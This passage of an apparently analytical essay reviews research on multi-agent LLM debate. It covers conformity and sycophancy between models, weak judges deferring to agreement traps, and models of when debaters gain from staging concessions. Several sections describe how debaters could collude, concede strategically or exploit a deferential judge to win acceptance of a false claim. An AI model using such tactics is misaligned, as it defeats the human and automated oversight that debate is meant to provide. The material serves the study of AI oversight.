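A concession can be poor evidence even when nobody staged it. A language model may change its answer because its answers vary from one attempt to the next, because other speakers disagree with it, or because somebody has given it a reason. Hao and colleagues separated these causes. Their data also allow a rough estimate of h1, the chance that an unscripted opponent concedes to a true claim, and h0, the chance that it concedes to a false one.

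### Three causes of a flip

In Hao and colleagues' experiment, five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 exam questions and disagreed on 1,040 of them, which gave 5,200 answers to reconsider. Each copy reconsidered each of these answers in three separate conversations. In the first it saw only its own previous answer, the second added the other copies' answers, and the third added their reasoning too.

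Comparing the three conversations identifies the cause of a flip by elimination. A flip is spontaneous if the copy changes its answer when it reconsiders alone. It is conformity if the copy keeps its answer alone but switches to another copy's answer once it sees what the others chose. It counts as persuasion if the copy switches only when it also sees their reasoning.

Suppose the question is which purchase would cut an old house's heating bill most. B picks a new gas boiler, three copies pick a heat pump and one picks thicker curtains. B is then asked again in three conversations. In the first, B reconsiders alone and picks the boiler again, which rules out a spontaneous flip. In the second, B sees the other answers and still picks the boiler, which rules out conformity. In the third, B also sees the reasoning and switches to the heat pump, so this is persuasion. If B had switched in the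 second conversation, the flip would have been conformity, even if B had praised the point about sizing in the third.

The homeowner reads only the third conversation. In that condition, the copies changed about 2,630 of the 5,200 answers, but only 487 of those changes (fewer than one in five) depended on the reasoning.

| What happened to the answer | Number | Share of all answers | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
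|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous flip | 1,923 | 37% | 38% | 24% | 39% |
| Conformity | 960 | 18% | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Persuasion | 487 | 9% | 30% | 34% | 36% |
| No change in any condition | 1,687 | 32% | – | – | – |
| Other | 143 | 3% | – | – | – |

The directions in the first row follow from the accuracy figures for each condition. An earlier version of the paper described 64% of the conforming flips as right-to-wrong. That figure matches the right-to-wrong and wrong-to-wrong flips combined. The revised version separates them and has slightly more wrong-to-right flips than right-to-wrong ones.

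A copy reconsidering alone abandoned a right answer about 24% of the time and replaced a wrong answer with the right one about 22% of the time. Because these rates are so close, a spontaneous flip is almost no evidence of which answer is true. Spontaneous flips look helpful in the table mainly because 63% of the answers were wrong to begin with.

Some of this instability comes from the wording of the request. Hao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 198 graduate-level science questions, and it changed 9% of its answers when asked to answer again and 17% when asked to reconsider. Some of the instability is random, because three identical first requests got answers that were not all the same on 31% of the questions, even though the researchers had set the model to vary its output as little as possible.

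Noise also makes the causes harder to tell apart. A copy that wavers between two answers may, by chance, repeat its answer when it reconsiders alone and then switch in the next conversation, which would count as conformity. Hao and colleagues asked each copy to reconsider alone only once, so the shares for conformity and persuasion probably include some flips that had no cause outside the model. Asking ten times would give a more reliable baseline.

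Other models gave very different results. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, changed only 12% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Seeing what the other copies had chosen seems to have made Qwen3-Plus more stable, since it then changed only 48%. A concession from a model that changes about three-quarters of its answers on its own deserves much less weight than one from a model that rarely changes them, but readers can't adjust for this unless they know the model's record.

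### How a bad argument compares with a bare claim

Hao and colleagues tested whether models ignore empty reasons, as they would if they responded only to good ones. In 500 cases, a single peer proposed a wrong answer. The peer stated the answer, insisted it was correct, added a few paragraphs of generic text, or gave a plausible but mistaken argument about the question itself. The generic text, such as "this option fits the overall context of the question", would have suited any answer.

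| What the peer provided | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64% | 20% | 23% |
| An assertion that it is correct | 65% | 24% | 38% |
| Generic text | 78% | 12% | 36% |
| A specific, mistaken argument | 87% | 37% | 54% |

The percentages measure how often each model adopted the wrong answer. Compared with a bare assertion, generic text made GPT-4o more likely to switch to that answer and DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely, and it hardly affected Qwen3-Plus. All three models switched more often after a specific argument than after generic text, by 9 to 25 percentage points.

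These rates are too high to apply to ordinary discussions, because Hao and colleagues picked questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. The prompt also told every model that its own previous answer had been right, but in 193 of the 500 cases GPT-4o had actually given the wrong answer that the peer was now proposing, so it was sometimes returning to its own earlier answer when it conceded. The differences between kinds of message are more reliable than any single rate. They suggest that an operator who lets B respond freely can still get B to accept a false claim fairly often by giving A a detailed argument.

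### Sycophancy between agents

Language models give way to other speakers partly because of sycophancy. Yao and colleagues adjusted it with prompts on an eight-step scale, from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently to a "peacemaker" that puts harmony ahead of accuracy. According to *The Cost of Consensus*, sycophancy between agents made groups settle too early and left them less accurate than a single model. The same paper cites work by Andrea Wynn and colleagues in which accuracy fell during debates even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones.

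*Too Polite to Disagree* (Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026) examined how agreement with a mistaken user spreads through a group of models. A user endorsed a wrong answer to an exam question, and six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters each judged in one word whether the user was correct. In later rounds, each model saw the others' latest verdicts and could change its own. Accuracy fell over the rounds. The smaller models changed their verdicts most, and the smallest Llama model also had a disproportionate influence on the others. It accounted for 23% to 27% of the changes in each of the other models, compared with the 20% expected if all five peers had equal influence.

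In other runs, the prompt labelled each peer by how often it had sided with mistaken users in earlier tests. With these labels, the group's majority verdict was 10.5 percentage points more accurate at the end of the discussion. On 15 further subjects, Kasprova and colleagues report a gain of 14 points.

The user was wrong every time, however, so a model could have scored 100% by always disagreeing. Labels that warn about sycophancy may have made the models more contrary without making them better judges. Random labels helped less than real ones, so the warning alone probably doesn't explain the whole gain. A fair test would still need to include users who are right. The experiment also measured agreement with the user, and the models exchanged only one-word verdicts, so none of them gave way to an argument.

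Researchers disagree about why models give way. Kasprova and colleagues write that training on human ratings encourages it, but Kumarappan and Mujoo, in *Not Just RLHF*, found the same pattern across four model families in base models, which have not had that training. Their setups turned correct answers into incorrect ones 44% to 98% of the time. They traced the errors to a few middle layers using activation patching, which swaps a model's internal signals between runs to see which ones change the answer. In their account, the weakness comes from the original training on text, and the later training partly corrects it. If so, a developer couldn't remove the problem just by changing how people rate answers.

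How easily people change their minds may be a poor guide to how easily an AI does. In *Testing the Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans*, Flamino, Modi and colleagues (2024) ran 37 games in which students and agents built on GPT-4 and Llama 2 discussed the best diet in private pairs. Players earned points for converting others and for holding the most common opinion at the end. The agents' odds of changing their opinion after a conversation were 6.1 times those of the humans.

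That figure gives equal weight to conversations with humans and with agents. Without that weighting, the agents changed their opinion after 23% of conversations and the humans after 10%, a smaller but still clear gap. The agents changed their opinion most often after talking to humans (32% of those conversations), although they rated humans as much less confident than other agents. These are old models. The game also rewarded joining the majority, but the humans played under the same rules.

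### Numbers, ability and length

Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, measured which features of the other speakers matter most. One agent made a final decision after reading answers from five peers, each with a short reason. Some peers had instructions to argue for the same wrong answer, and the rest answered honestly. The deciding agent's errors show what influences a model that has to weigh other agents' arguments, but they aren't flips, because the agent gave no answer of its own first.

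The table shows the deciding agent's accuracy. GPT-4o answered science and mathematics questions with ten answer options. The reasoning model o4-mini answered questions about race and ethnicity for which the correct answer was that the text didn't give enough information.

| Peers arguing for the wrong answer | GPT-4o | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 99% |
| 1 | 51% | 99% |
| 2 | 48% | 99% |
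| 3 | 41% | 67% |
| 4 | 29% | 55% |
| 5 | 20% | 28% |

GPT-4o got 47% right without any peers, and less than half that with five misleading ones. One or two misleading peers did little damage, and o4-mini's accuracy fell most sharply when they became a majority. In one case, the text said that a man had thrown a bottle at a bartender, and the question was who had started the fight. A Qwen model answered that nobody could tell and, when asked for its reasoning, cited "the majority of the responses". Each misleading peer replaced an honest one, so part of the decline reflects lost help rather than added pressure.

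Ko and colleagues tested expertise by varying how capable the misleading peers were, without giving any of them a title. With three misleading peers, a small Qwen model (7 billion parameters) scored 30% on exam questions when the peers were copies of it, 23% when they were a larger Qwen model, and 25% when they were GPT-4o. The larger Qwen model therefore lowered accuracy slightly more than GPT-4o, a generally stronger model from another developer. A more capable peer may write better arguments for a wrong answer, so this tests argument quality as much as apparent expertise.

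Claiming expertise had less consistent effects. The accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fell by up to 7 points when misleading peers presented themselves as experienced authorities or used logical or emotional appeals, on questions where the text left the answer open. These styles had no effect on similar questions where the text made the answer clear, and they made little difference to the smaller Qwen model.

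The length of the argument mattered less than Ko and colleagues' summary suggests. They had a single misleading peer expand its reason from one sentence to three paragraphs. On questions about gender where the text contained the answer, the larger Qwen model's accuracy fell from 81% to 72%. But on the exam questions, the difference in accuracy was under three points for both Qwen models in every subject group.

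When two systems argue, A can't outnumber B, so A probably has the best chance of winning an undeserved concession if it is more capable than B and related to it. An operator could pair a strong A with a weaker B from the same developer and get more concessions without scripting any of them.

### Refusing to give way

A model can also keep a wrong answer after seeing the right one. Hao and colleagues' data contain 920 cases in which GPT-4o gave a wrong answer, repeated it when reconsidering alone, and had at least one peer with the right answer. GPT-4o switched to the right answer in 38% of these cases when it saw only its peers' answers, and in 48% when it also saw their reasoning.

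GPT-4o was hardest to correct when three of its four peers shared its mistake. The one correct peer then persuaded it 19% of the time with a bare answer and 15% of the time with reasoning. Staying with a majority of four may be sensible, but these four were copies of one model, so their agreement was weak evidence.

It is hard to reduce bad concessions without increasing this kind of stubbornness. Hao and colleagues instructed the model not to switch merely because others disagreed, and to switch only if it could name a concrete fault in its first answer. They first tested this on correct answers that the model had kept when merely asked to reconsider, selecting the 20% most at risk. The instruction reduced switches to a wrong answer in this group from 53% to 39%.

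But that test used the answer key to decide which answers to protect. When Hao and colleagues chose them without the key, the prompt reduced switches to right answers by 2.1 points and switches from right to wrong by 1.4, with no detectable change in accuracy. Their method predicted fairly well which answers would change. Given one answer that later changed and one that didn't, it rated the first as more likely to change 80% of the time. This fell to 66% for picking out right answers that would turn wrong.

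### Training for both

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, tried to train models to make the distinction. Two small models discussed trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn the software generated several alternative replies, prompting the model to be accepting for some and to resist for others. It then continued the conversation from each reply, producing a tree of possible conversations.

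Each reply y then received a score,

s(y) = correct(y) + the sum of s(y′) over the replies y′ that follow it,

where correct(y) is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 otherwise. In one example, a model had correctly named Shirley Bassey as the only singer to record three James Bond themes, and the other model suggested Paul McCartney. A reply that stuck with Bassey scored 3, one point for itself and two for later replies that were also right. A reply that gave in scored 0. If the first model had started with McCartney and the other had suggested Bassey, giving in would have scored higher.

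Training then made the higher-scoring reply in each pair more likely. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used equal numbers of pairs that rewarded resisting persuasion and pairs that rewarded accepting it. For Llama-3.1-70B, this training cut the rate at which the model adopted misinformation by 38 percentage points and stopped it from changing answers when merely asked whether it was sure. On a test that mixed good and bad persuasion, average accuracy across three models rose from 49% to 64%. Models trained only to resist also withstood misinformation better, but they did badly on the mixed test because they rejected correct answers too.

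The training also helped models work together. Before training, a team of one strong and one weak Llama model lost 8.7 points of accuracy if the wrong one spoke first. Afterwards, the order hardly mattered, and average team accuracy rose from 71.7% to 74.2%.

The trained models seem to have learned to compare answers rather than arguments. They switched to a proposed answer when they had given it a high probability and their own a low one, and the other speaker's apparent confidence made little difference. A concession from such a model could be useful evidence about which answer it gives a higher probability. But it wouldn't show that A's reply about sizing was good, which is what the homeowner takes it to show.

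Later methods have mostly aimed to reduce sycophancy toward users. Kasprova and colleagues describe two from 2025. Haoxi Li and colleagues find the parts of a model that contribute to sycophancy and change their weight, while Mohammad Beigi and colleagues use reinforcement learning on the model's reasoning. Both methods require access to the model itself, unlike the peer labels that Kasprova and colleagues tested or the cautionary prompt that Hao and colleagues added. None of these results shows whether a model trained on trivia would still balance the two when arguing about heat pumps with a more capable opponent.

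### What an unscripted concession is worth

Hao and colleagues' figures give rough estimates of h1 and h0 for GPT-4o. The estimate of h1 is how often copies with a wrong answer and a correct peer adopted the right answer. The estimate of h0 is how often copies with the right answer adopted a wrong one. Copies with right answers had more peers agreeing with them, so both rates need weighting to the same mix of peer support.

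| What the copy saw | h1 | h0 | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a concession, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 33% | 24% | 1.4 | 0.58 |
| Answers and reasoning | 40% | 32% | 1.3 | 0.56 |

The invented opponent in the earlier heat pump calculation had a ratio of 6, which justified a belief of 0.86. GPT-4o's concessions justify a much lower one. Reading the reasoning made it give way more often to both right and wrong answers, so its concessions became no more informative. The estimate covers only questions on which the copies disagreed. It also leaves out answers that flipped spontaneously, and including them would probably bring the ratio closer to 1. A newer or better-trained model could have a higher ratio.

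B's stated confidence would not help the homeowner much. GPT-4o rated its confidence at 99 out of 100 on average when its first answer was right and 97 when it was wrong.

Staged concessions are also harder to detect when honest models concede often. Suppose an operator stages a concession in a tenth of all exchanges. If honest models conceded in 10% of exchanges, the overall rate would rise to 19%, and an auditor comparing these exchanges with a set containing no staged concessions would need about 240 of each for an 80% chance of noticing the difference. If honest models conceded in 36%, roughly the average of GPT-4o's two rates after it had seen the reasoning, the overall rate would rise only to about 42%, and the auditor would need about 900 of each. Even then, the auditor would know only that somebody was staging concessions, and couldn't tell the homeowner whether B's was one of them.

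## What debate judges do when the debaters agree

In most debate experiments the judge never sees the debaters agree, because each debater must defend an assigned position to the end. Jiang and colleagues dropped this rule in a procedure called Disagreement Resolution. They tell both debaters to find the truth rather than to win, and each may keep its own answer or adopt the other's. The idea comes from mediation, where a third party helps two sides settle a dispute instead of ruling on it. In every set of questions, at least 96% of the exchanges ended in agreement, so the results show how a weak judge responds when the debaters agree.

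### How Disagreement Resolution works

Two debaters first answer a multiple-choice question separately. Jiang and colleagues kept only the questions on which the two disagreed and exactly one was right. The exchange then runs for up to five turns, and in each turn both debaters do the following at the same time:

1. Read the other debater's latest answer and reasoning.
2. List every point of conflict and say who has the stronger case on each. The aim is to find the crux, the disputed premise or step on which the disagreement turns.
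3. Keep their own answer or adopt the other's, and report low, medium or high confidence.
4. Write out their reasoning for the answer they now hold.

The exchange stops as soon as the debaters' two answers match. The judge then picks the final answer and has no other role.

A debate can end with both debaters holding the right answer, both holding the same wrong answer (an agreement trap), or the two still disagreeing. A debate with fixed positions can only end in disagreement.

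Because the debaters choose simultaneously, they sometimes swap answers. One question was which intermediate result leads to 24 when a player combines 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each of the four numbers once. GPT-4o answered 6. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 3/7, which is right, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. In the first turn each adopted the other's answer. Claude accepted 3 × 7 + 3, which makes 24 but leaves out one seven. Both switched back in the second turn. In the third, GPT-4o switched to 3/7 again, while Claude noticed the missing seven and kept its answer. If GPT-4o had kept its 6 in the first turn, the exchange would have ended there with both models wrong.

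### How accurate the judges were

GPT-4o debated Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 debated Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The 620 questions came from three collections of expert-level exam questions.

| Help the judge received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two advisers who never read each other's arguments | 57.0% |
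| Disagreement Resolution | 62.1% |

Disagreement Resolution did better than debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge, debaters and question set, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. But debate was a weak baseline. One of the two answers was always right, so picking one at random would have scored 50%. Always choosing the better debater's first answer would have averaged 64.6%, slightly more than Disagreement Resolution achieved.

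That last comparison understates how useful the discussion was, since a judge may not know which debater is better. In a second analysis, Jiang and colleagues removed questions until the two debaters in each pair started out right about equally often, so that always following either one would score about 50%. Averaged over the 12 combinations, Disagreement Resolution then scored 59% and debate 42%. So when the debaters could change their answers, they moved towards the truth on balance.

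By December 2026, these models were one to two and a half years old. Jiang and colleagues put leading models' accuracy at roughly 20% to 40% on Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three collections. Newer debaters would probably start with the right answer more often, but the questions they still disagreed on would be harder, so their agreements might be no more reliable.

### What the judge did with a joint answer

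The judge, GPT-4o-mini, adopted the debaters' joint answer in 363 of 365 cases with the first pair and in all 242 cases with the second. About 40% of its final answers were wrong with the first pair and 32% with the second. The debaters failed to agree on only 12 questions in total, so nearly all of these errors were agreement traps. The judge must have endorsed at least 215 wrong joint answers and overruled at most two.

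The judge was told to confirm that the debaters' shared reasoning was sound and to choose another answer if it wasn't. But it was also told to rely on logical coherence instead of its knowledge of the subject, and two debaters who have just persuaded each other of an answer can probably give a coherent argument for it.

Deferring was also reasonable for such a weak judge. On its own, GPT-4o-mini got between 11% and 25% of the questions right, depending on the collection and the pair, so a joint answer that was right 60% of the time was much better than its own. Adopting that answer would be over-trust only if the judge were too confident in it, say 90% confident, and Jiang and colleagues did not ask the judges how confident they were. This distinction matters less in training, where the debaters would get the full reward for every trap the judge endorsed.

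The judge may not have known that anybody had conceded. In the formal description of the procedure, the judge reads the whole exchange, but the example prompt contains only each debater's latest answer and reasoning, the number of turns, and a line stating that the debaters agree. A judge reading that prompt can't tell which debater changed its mind, so the experiment measures deference to agreement. Showing the judge B's "I am convinced" might increase that deference, or a full transcript might reduce it by showing how easily the debaters had changed their answers, as in the puzzle about 24.

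### What these debaters' concessions were worth

Jiang and colleagues also recorded how often each debater kept or gave up right and wrong answers in each turn. Those rates give estimates of h1, the chance of conceding to a true claim, and h0, the chance of conceding to a false one.

| Debater | Gave up a wrong answer (h1) | Gave up a right answer (h0) | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a concession, starting from 0.5 |
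|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 86% | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 44% | 1.1 | 0.52 |
| GLM-4.6 | 69% | 59% | 1.2 | 0.54 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 48% | 27% | 1.8 | 0.64 |

GPT-4o gave way at practically the same rate whether it was right or wrong, so its concessions were practically no evidence of which answer was right. Only Kimi K2 Thinking gave up wrong answers at a much higher rate than right ones. These rates are calculated per turn, so a debater that switched back and forth on one question is counted several times. They are still broadly in line with the ratios of 1.3 and 1.4 from Hao and colleagues' data on GPT-4o.

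The debaters' stated confidence wouldn't have helped the judge spot the bad concessions. Jiang and colleagues attribute much of the procedure's success to calibration, the match between a debater's confidence and how often it is right. They converted high, medium and low confidence to probabilities of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, then averaged the squared distance from the outcome, so a lower score is better. The debaters scored about 0.1 when they ended a turn with the right answer and about 0.5 when they ended with the wrong one. However, a model that always reported high confidence would score 0.06 and 0.56. GLM-4.6 scored 0.07 when it conceded to the truth and 0.55 when it conceded to a falsehood, so it must have reported high confidence nearly always.

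Instructions about tone had little effect on accuracy. On one collection of 126 questions, Jiang and colleagues told a debater either to make the other side feel validated or to state disagreement plainly. Neither instruction changed the number of correct final answers by more than one. Neither told the debater which answer to end up with, though, so this finding does not show that an operator's instructions are harmless in general.

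### Judges that check for themselves

GPT-4o-mini may defer partly because it is an old, small model. Using the first pair of debaters, Jiang and colleagues compared judges of different strength. The weakest did 6.3 percentage points better with Disagreement Resolution than with debate, but the two stronger levels did better with debate, by 3.7 and 2.8 points. They suggest that a stronger judge can follow a complicated dispute and learn from the conflict, which an agreement removes.

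Elasky and colleagues used newer models and studied whether judges worked through a proposed solution themselves. In their debates, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution at the start and can't switch later, so a critic that agrees is endorsing the solution, not conceding. Among correct verdicts, Claude Opus 4.5 checked the solution itself in at least 98% of cases, with or without a critic. Some judges checked less often when there was a critic, including the open model gpt-oss-20B, which checked in 67–82% of cases without a critic and 16–31% with one.

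The better judges still depended on the critic despite checking. In the three pairings where the critic helped, the judges scored within three points of the critic at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The critics mostly erred by endorsing wrong solutions, rather than by inventing objections to right ones. A judge that scores this close to its critic probably accepts many of those mistaken endorsements too. The figures on checking can't show whether it does, because they cover only the verdicts that the judge got right.

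In the same three pairings, removing everything after the opening statements left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. If judges form their view that early, a critic's late "I am convinced" might have little effect. But a reversal would give the judge new information, unlike a second defence of the same position, and these debates didn't test its effect because Elasky and colleagues' rules excluded reversals.

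### When both debaters arrange to be wrong

Jiang and colleagues give a formula for the judge's accuracy under Disagreement Resolution. In slightly simplified form it is

accuracy ≈ (1 − e₁) × P(both right) + (1 − e₂) × q × P(no agreement),

where e₁ is the chance that the judge rejects a joint answer, e₂ is the chance that it rejects both answers when the debaters disagree, and q is the chance that it picks the right one of the two. Agreement traps add nothing to accuracy, so they don't appear.

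If both debaters arrange to agree on a falsehood, P(both right) and P(no agreement) are both zero, so accuracy is also zero unless the judge overrules them and picks the right answer. GPT-4o-mini overruled 2 of 607 joint answers. At that rate, it would be right at most 0.3% of the time.

The formula also shows why a better judge might not help. When nearly every exchange ends in agreement, the judge's ability to choose between two answers barely affects the result. Jiang and colleagues present this as an advantage, because a weak judge then does almost as well as a strong one. But if the debaters are dishonest, a stronger judge barely improves the result unless it is also more willing to reject an answer they agree on.

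One of Jiang and colleagues' proofs relies on a staged concession to show that advice can harm a judge who is at least as capable as the advisers. Two equally capable debaters start with different answers, one of which is right, and always settle on the first debater's. Because the debaters are equally capable, the first is right half the time, so a judge who follows their agreements will score about 50%, even if it would have scored 70% without advice. GPT-4o-mini would still gain from such a pair, since it scored at most 25% alone on these questions, but the concession would not indicate which of the two answers is right.

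The experiments assume that debaters follow their instructions and reason reliably. Jiang and colleagues write that debate and Disagreement Resolution are similarly vulnerable if a debater is fundamentally dishonest, but their data suggest that this is not the case when only one debater is dishonest.

A debater that defended a wrong answer and never conceded would change very little in a debate with fixed positions, because one side always defends a wrong answer anyway, and the judge scores about 49%. Under Disagreement Resolution, the dishonest debater would have five chances to persuade the honest one. Kimi K2 Thinking, the steadiest of the four models, gave up a right answer in 27% of turns. If turns were independent, it would have a 79% chance of conceding at least once in five turns, and Claude Sonnet 4 would have about a 95% chance.

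The real figures could be lower, because a debater that has resisted twice may well keep resisting. Even so, Disagreement Resolution could at best match debate here. If the honest debater holds out, the judge has to choose between two answers, as in a debate, but if the debater gives way, the judge nearly always accepts the false answer. If Kimi gave way 79% of the time and the judge guessed on the rest, the judge would be right about 10% of the time.

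The claim of similar vulnerability is more plausible when both debaters are dishonest. Two debaters with assigned positions can't agree on a falsehood, but the one assigned the right answer can argue for it badly. The judge would still see that answer and could check it, and the debater who argued badly would lose the reward for winning. Jiang and colleagues themselves warn that agreement traps could lead people to rely too much on automated results, and call for safeguards against collusive errors.

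### Debaters who start with the same answer

Debaters can also agree before they start arguing, because the rules that Irving and colleagues set out let both open with the same answer. The judge can still name a winner, but that no longer means choosing the better answer.

In 2020, AI safety researchers discussed the problem of debaters agreeing. They expected it to be common because the two debaters are usually copies of one neural network and tend to choose the same answer. One researcher proposed discarding these debates and drawing new answers or a new question, and suggested that if the answers matched on almost every draw, training was probably finished.

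Another objected that copies also agree early in training, long before their answers are any good. Discarding those debates would leave the network with no feedback on the questions where both copies make the same mistake. Drawing new answers to the same question might not help much either. Right answers may be rare early on, most random alternatives are worse than the network's usual answer, and the network may be unable to defend a right answer. Training would then push the network to give its usual answer more consistently.

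The first researcher considered this an ordinary exploration problem, which developers could solve by rewarding the debaters for varied answers early on and then phasing the reward out. That might well restore the feedback, but once the extra reward is gone and the copies agree again, a judge still can't tell from their agreement whether they have found the truth or share a mistake.

The researchers also considered ways to prevent agreement altogether:

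- The second debater could choose an answer different from the first's. The judge would then have reason to distrust the second debater, because the first had already taken what looked like the best answer. Hiding the order from the judge might fix this, unless the debaters found a way to reveal it.
- The developers could ask yes-or-no questions and assign the sides, as many later experiments have done. Many real questions don't have a yes-or-no answer, however, and the debaters may end up arguing about what the question means.
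- The debaters could defend claims about entirely different questions, with the judge deciding who argued better.

A related suggestion was that the judge should treat any unchallenged statement as one its speaker could have defended, so that silence counts as a small concession. Silence is evidence that the speaker could have defended the statement only if the other debater had time left to object and wanted to win. Two debaters who had agreed not to challenge each other's claims could therefore get the judge to accept false statements.

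In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026), models agreed more closely when their final answer was right than when it was wrong on school arithmetic problems, but not on multiple-choice exam questions. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro discussed the questions while a judge, also Claude Opus 4.6, scored from 0 to 1 how closely their positions agreed. On the multiple-choice questions, the score averaged 0.93 when the group's final answer was right and 0.95 when it was wrong. On the arithmetic problems, where the models had to produce a number instead of picking from a list, it averaged 0.85 when the answer was right and 0.38 when it was wrong.

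Agreement therefore seemed informative about arithmetic but not about the exam questions, though the evidence is thin. Morandi fitted these averages on 40 questions of each type. In the main test, the models got about 94% of the exam questions and 97% to 99% of the arithmetic problems right, so the averages for wrong answers probably come from two or three exam questions and perhaps one arithmetic problem.

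Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that model judges tend to make the same mistakes. The errors of ten judges had an average correlation, r, of 0.21, and the correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. Under a standard formula, n correlated judges are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, which is 3.5 for these ten and would be 1.7 for two. Someone who asks a second model to confirm a joint answer therefore gets less than a full second opinion.

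### Human judges

Debate appears to help people more reliably than it helps models. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge whether factual claims about it were true. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides over three rounds. In others, a single copy argued for one side, which was wrong about half the time. The judges could ask questions in both kinds of session.

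Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with a single adviser. Debate helped people with mainstream and sceptical views by about the same amount. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of single-adviser sessions. AI judges scored 69.8% without a persona, about the same as people, and 78.5% when Rahman and colleagues gave them personal profiles and beliefs modelled on human participants.

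*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and 507 human judges. The judges chose between two statements about a little-known technology, such as supersonic aircraft, before and after reading the arguments. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

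The gain of 16 points probably overstates the benefit. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the rise may reflect an unlucky first score. The percentages imply groups of roughly 90 and 80 people, so the nine-point difference between their final scores has a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

Models that judged the same debates without implanted beliefs had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. Gemma-3-4B, one of the judges in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, fell from 72% to 48%.

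Neither experiment shows how people treat a concession, because the debaters had assigned positions and kept them. Carro and colleagues required each debater to stick to one line of reasoning, since models trained to be truthful might otherwise have moved towards a shared position.

The sessions with one adviser may be the better guide to a staged concession, because nobody argues against the heat pump once B concedes. When the adviser in Rahman and colleagues' study defended a false answer, the share of judges with the right answer fell from 61% to 37%. A staged concession to a false claim might do less damage than that, because B's objections come first and some readers may remember them, or it might do more, because B ends up agreeing with the claim and the lone adviser had no such support.

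Judges can also give way to one another. Carro and colleagues put three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel, gave each a true or false belief about the topic, and had them read a debate and discuss it. When the panel had to reach a consensus, its accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Judges in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time, compared with 5% for judges in the majority. Human panels, which didn't have to agree, were about as accurate after discussion (62%) as before (63%).

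The make-up of the panel affected whether minority judges more often gave up right or wrong answers. On panels of three copies of one model, with no need for consensus, they gave up a right answer 26% of the time and a wrong one 18% of the time. That difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, a concession on such a panel is weak evidence against the answer the judge switches to. On panels of seven judges drawn from several models and given different personas, minority judges gave up a right answer 11% of the time and a wrong one 28% of the time, so a concession favours the answer the judge switches to by a likelihood ratio of about 2.5.

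## When two debaters gain from arranging a concession

Suppose A and B debate the heat pump, and the winner gets a reward of 1 while the loser gets nothing. If they are evenly matched, B earns 0.5 on average by contesting A's claim. If B concedes, it loses and earns nothing, so it should keep arguing even when its chance of winning is one in a hundred.

A can't trade for the concession either. The two rewards always add up to 1, so any arrangement that gives A more than it would earn by arguing gives B less, and A has nothing to offer in return. Repeating the debate a hundred times doesn't help, because the rewards then always add up to 100. By contrast, two sellers, like the pricing agents in the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, can both earn more at their customers' expense.

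This argument assumes that winning is all the debaters care about and that conceding always counts as losing.

### A debater that cares about the conclusion

Suppose B also wants the judge to accept that the heat pump would save money, whether or not that is true. B values this at V and a win at 1. If B contests the claim, half the time it wins and gets 1, and half the time it loses but gets V, so contesting is worth 0.5 + 0.5V. If B concedes, it cannot win, and the judge accepts the claim with probability d, so conceding is worth dV.

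In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini accepted 99.5% of the joint answers from one pair of debaters. With d = 0.995, B gains by conceding only if 0.995V exceeds 0.5 + 0.5V. This requires V to be above about 1.01, so B has to value the conclusion slightly more than a win. A gains from the concession whatever the value of V, because it wins.

If B would win a contested debate with probability p, conceding pays when

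V > p / (d − (1 − p)),

provided that d is greater than 1 − p. Otherwise it never pays.

| Chance that the judge accepts a conceded claim (d) | V needed if B would win half the time | V needed if B would win a fifth of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| 0.9 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.67 | Never pays |
| 0.6 | 5.00 | Never pays |
| 0.5 | Never pays | Never pays |

A less deferential judge raises the threshold, especially for a weak debater. If a debater loses four debates in five, the judge already accepts the claim it argues against 80% of the time, so the debater gains nothing by conceding to a judge who accepts 80% of conceded claims.

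But a sceptical judge doesn't remove B's motive. B could also lose by arguing badly, and if the judge always accepts the winner's claim, B gains from doing so whenever V is above 1, regardless of d.

### Rewards that make agreement cheap

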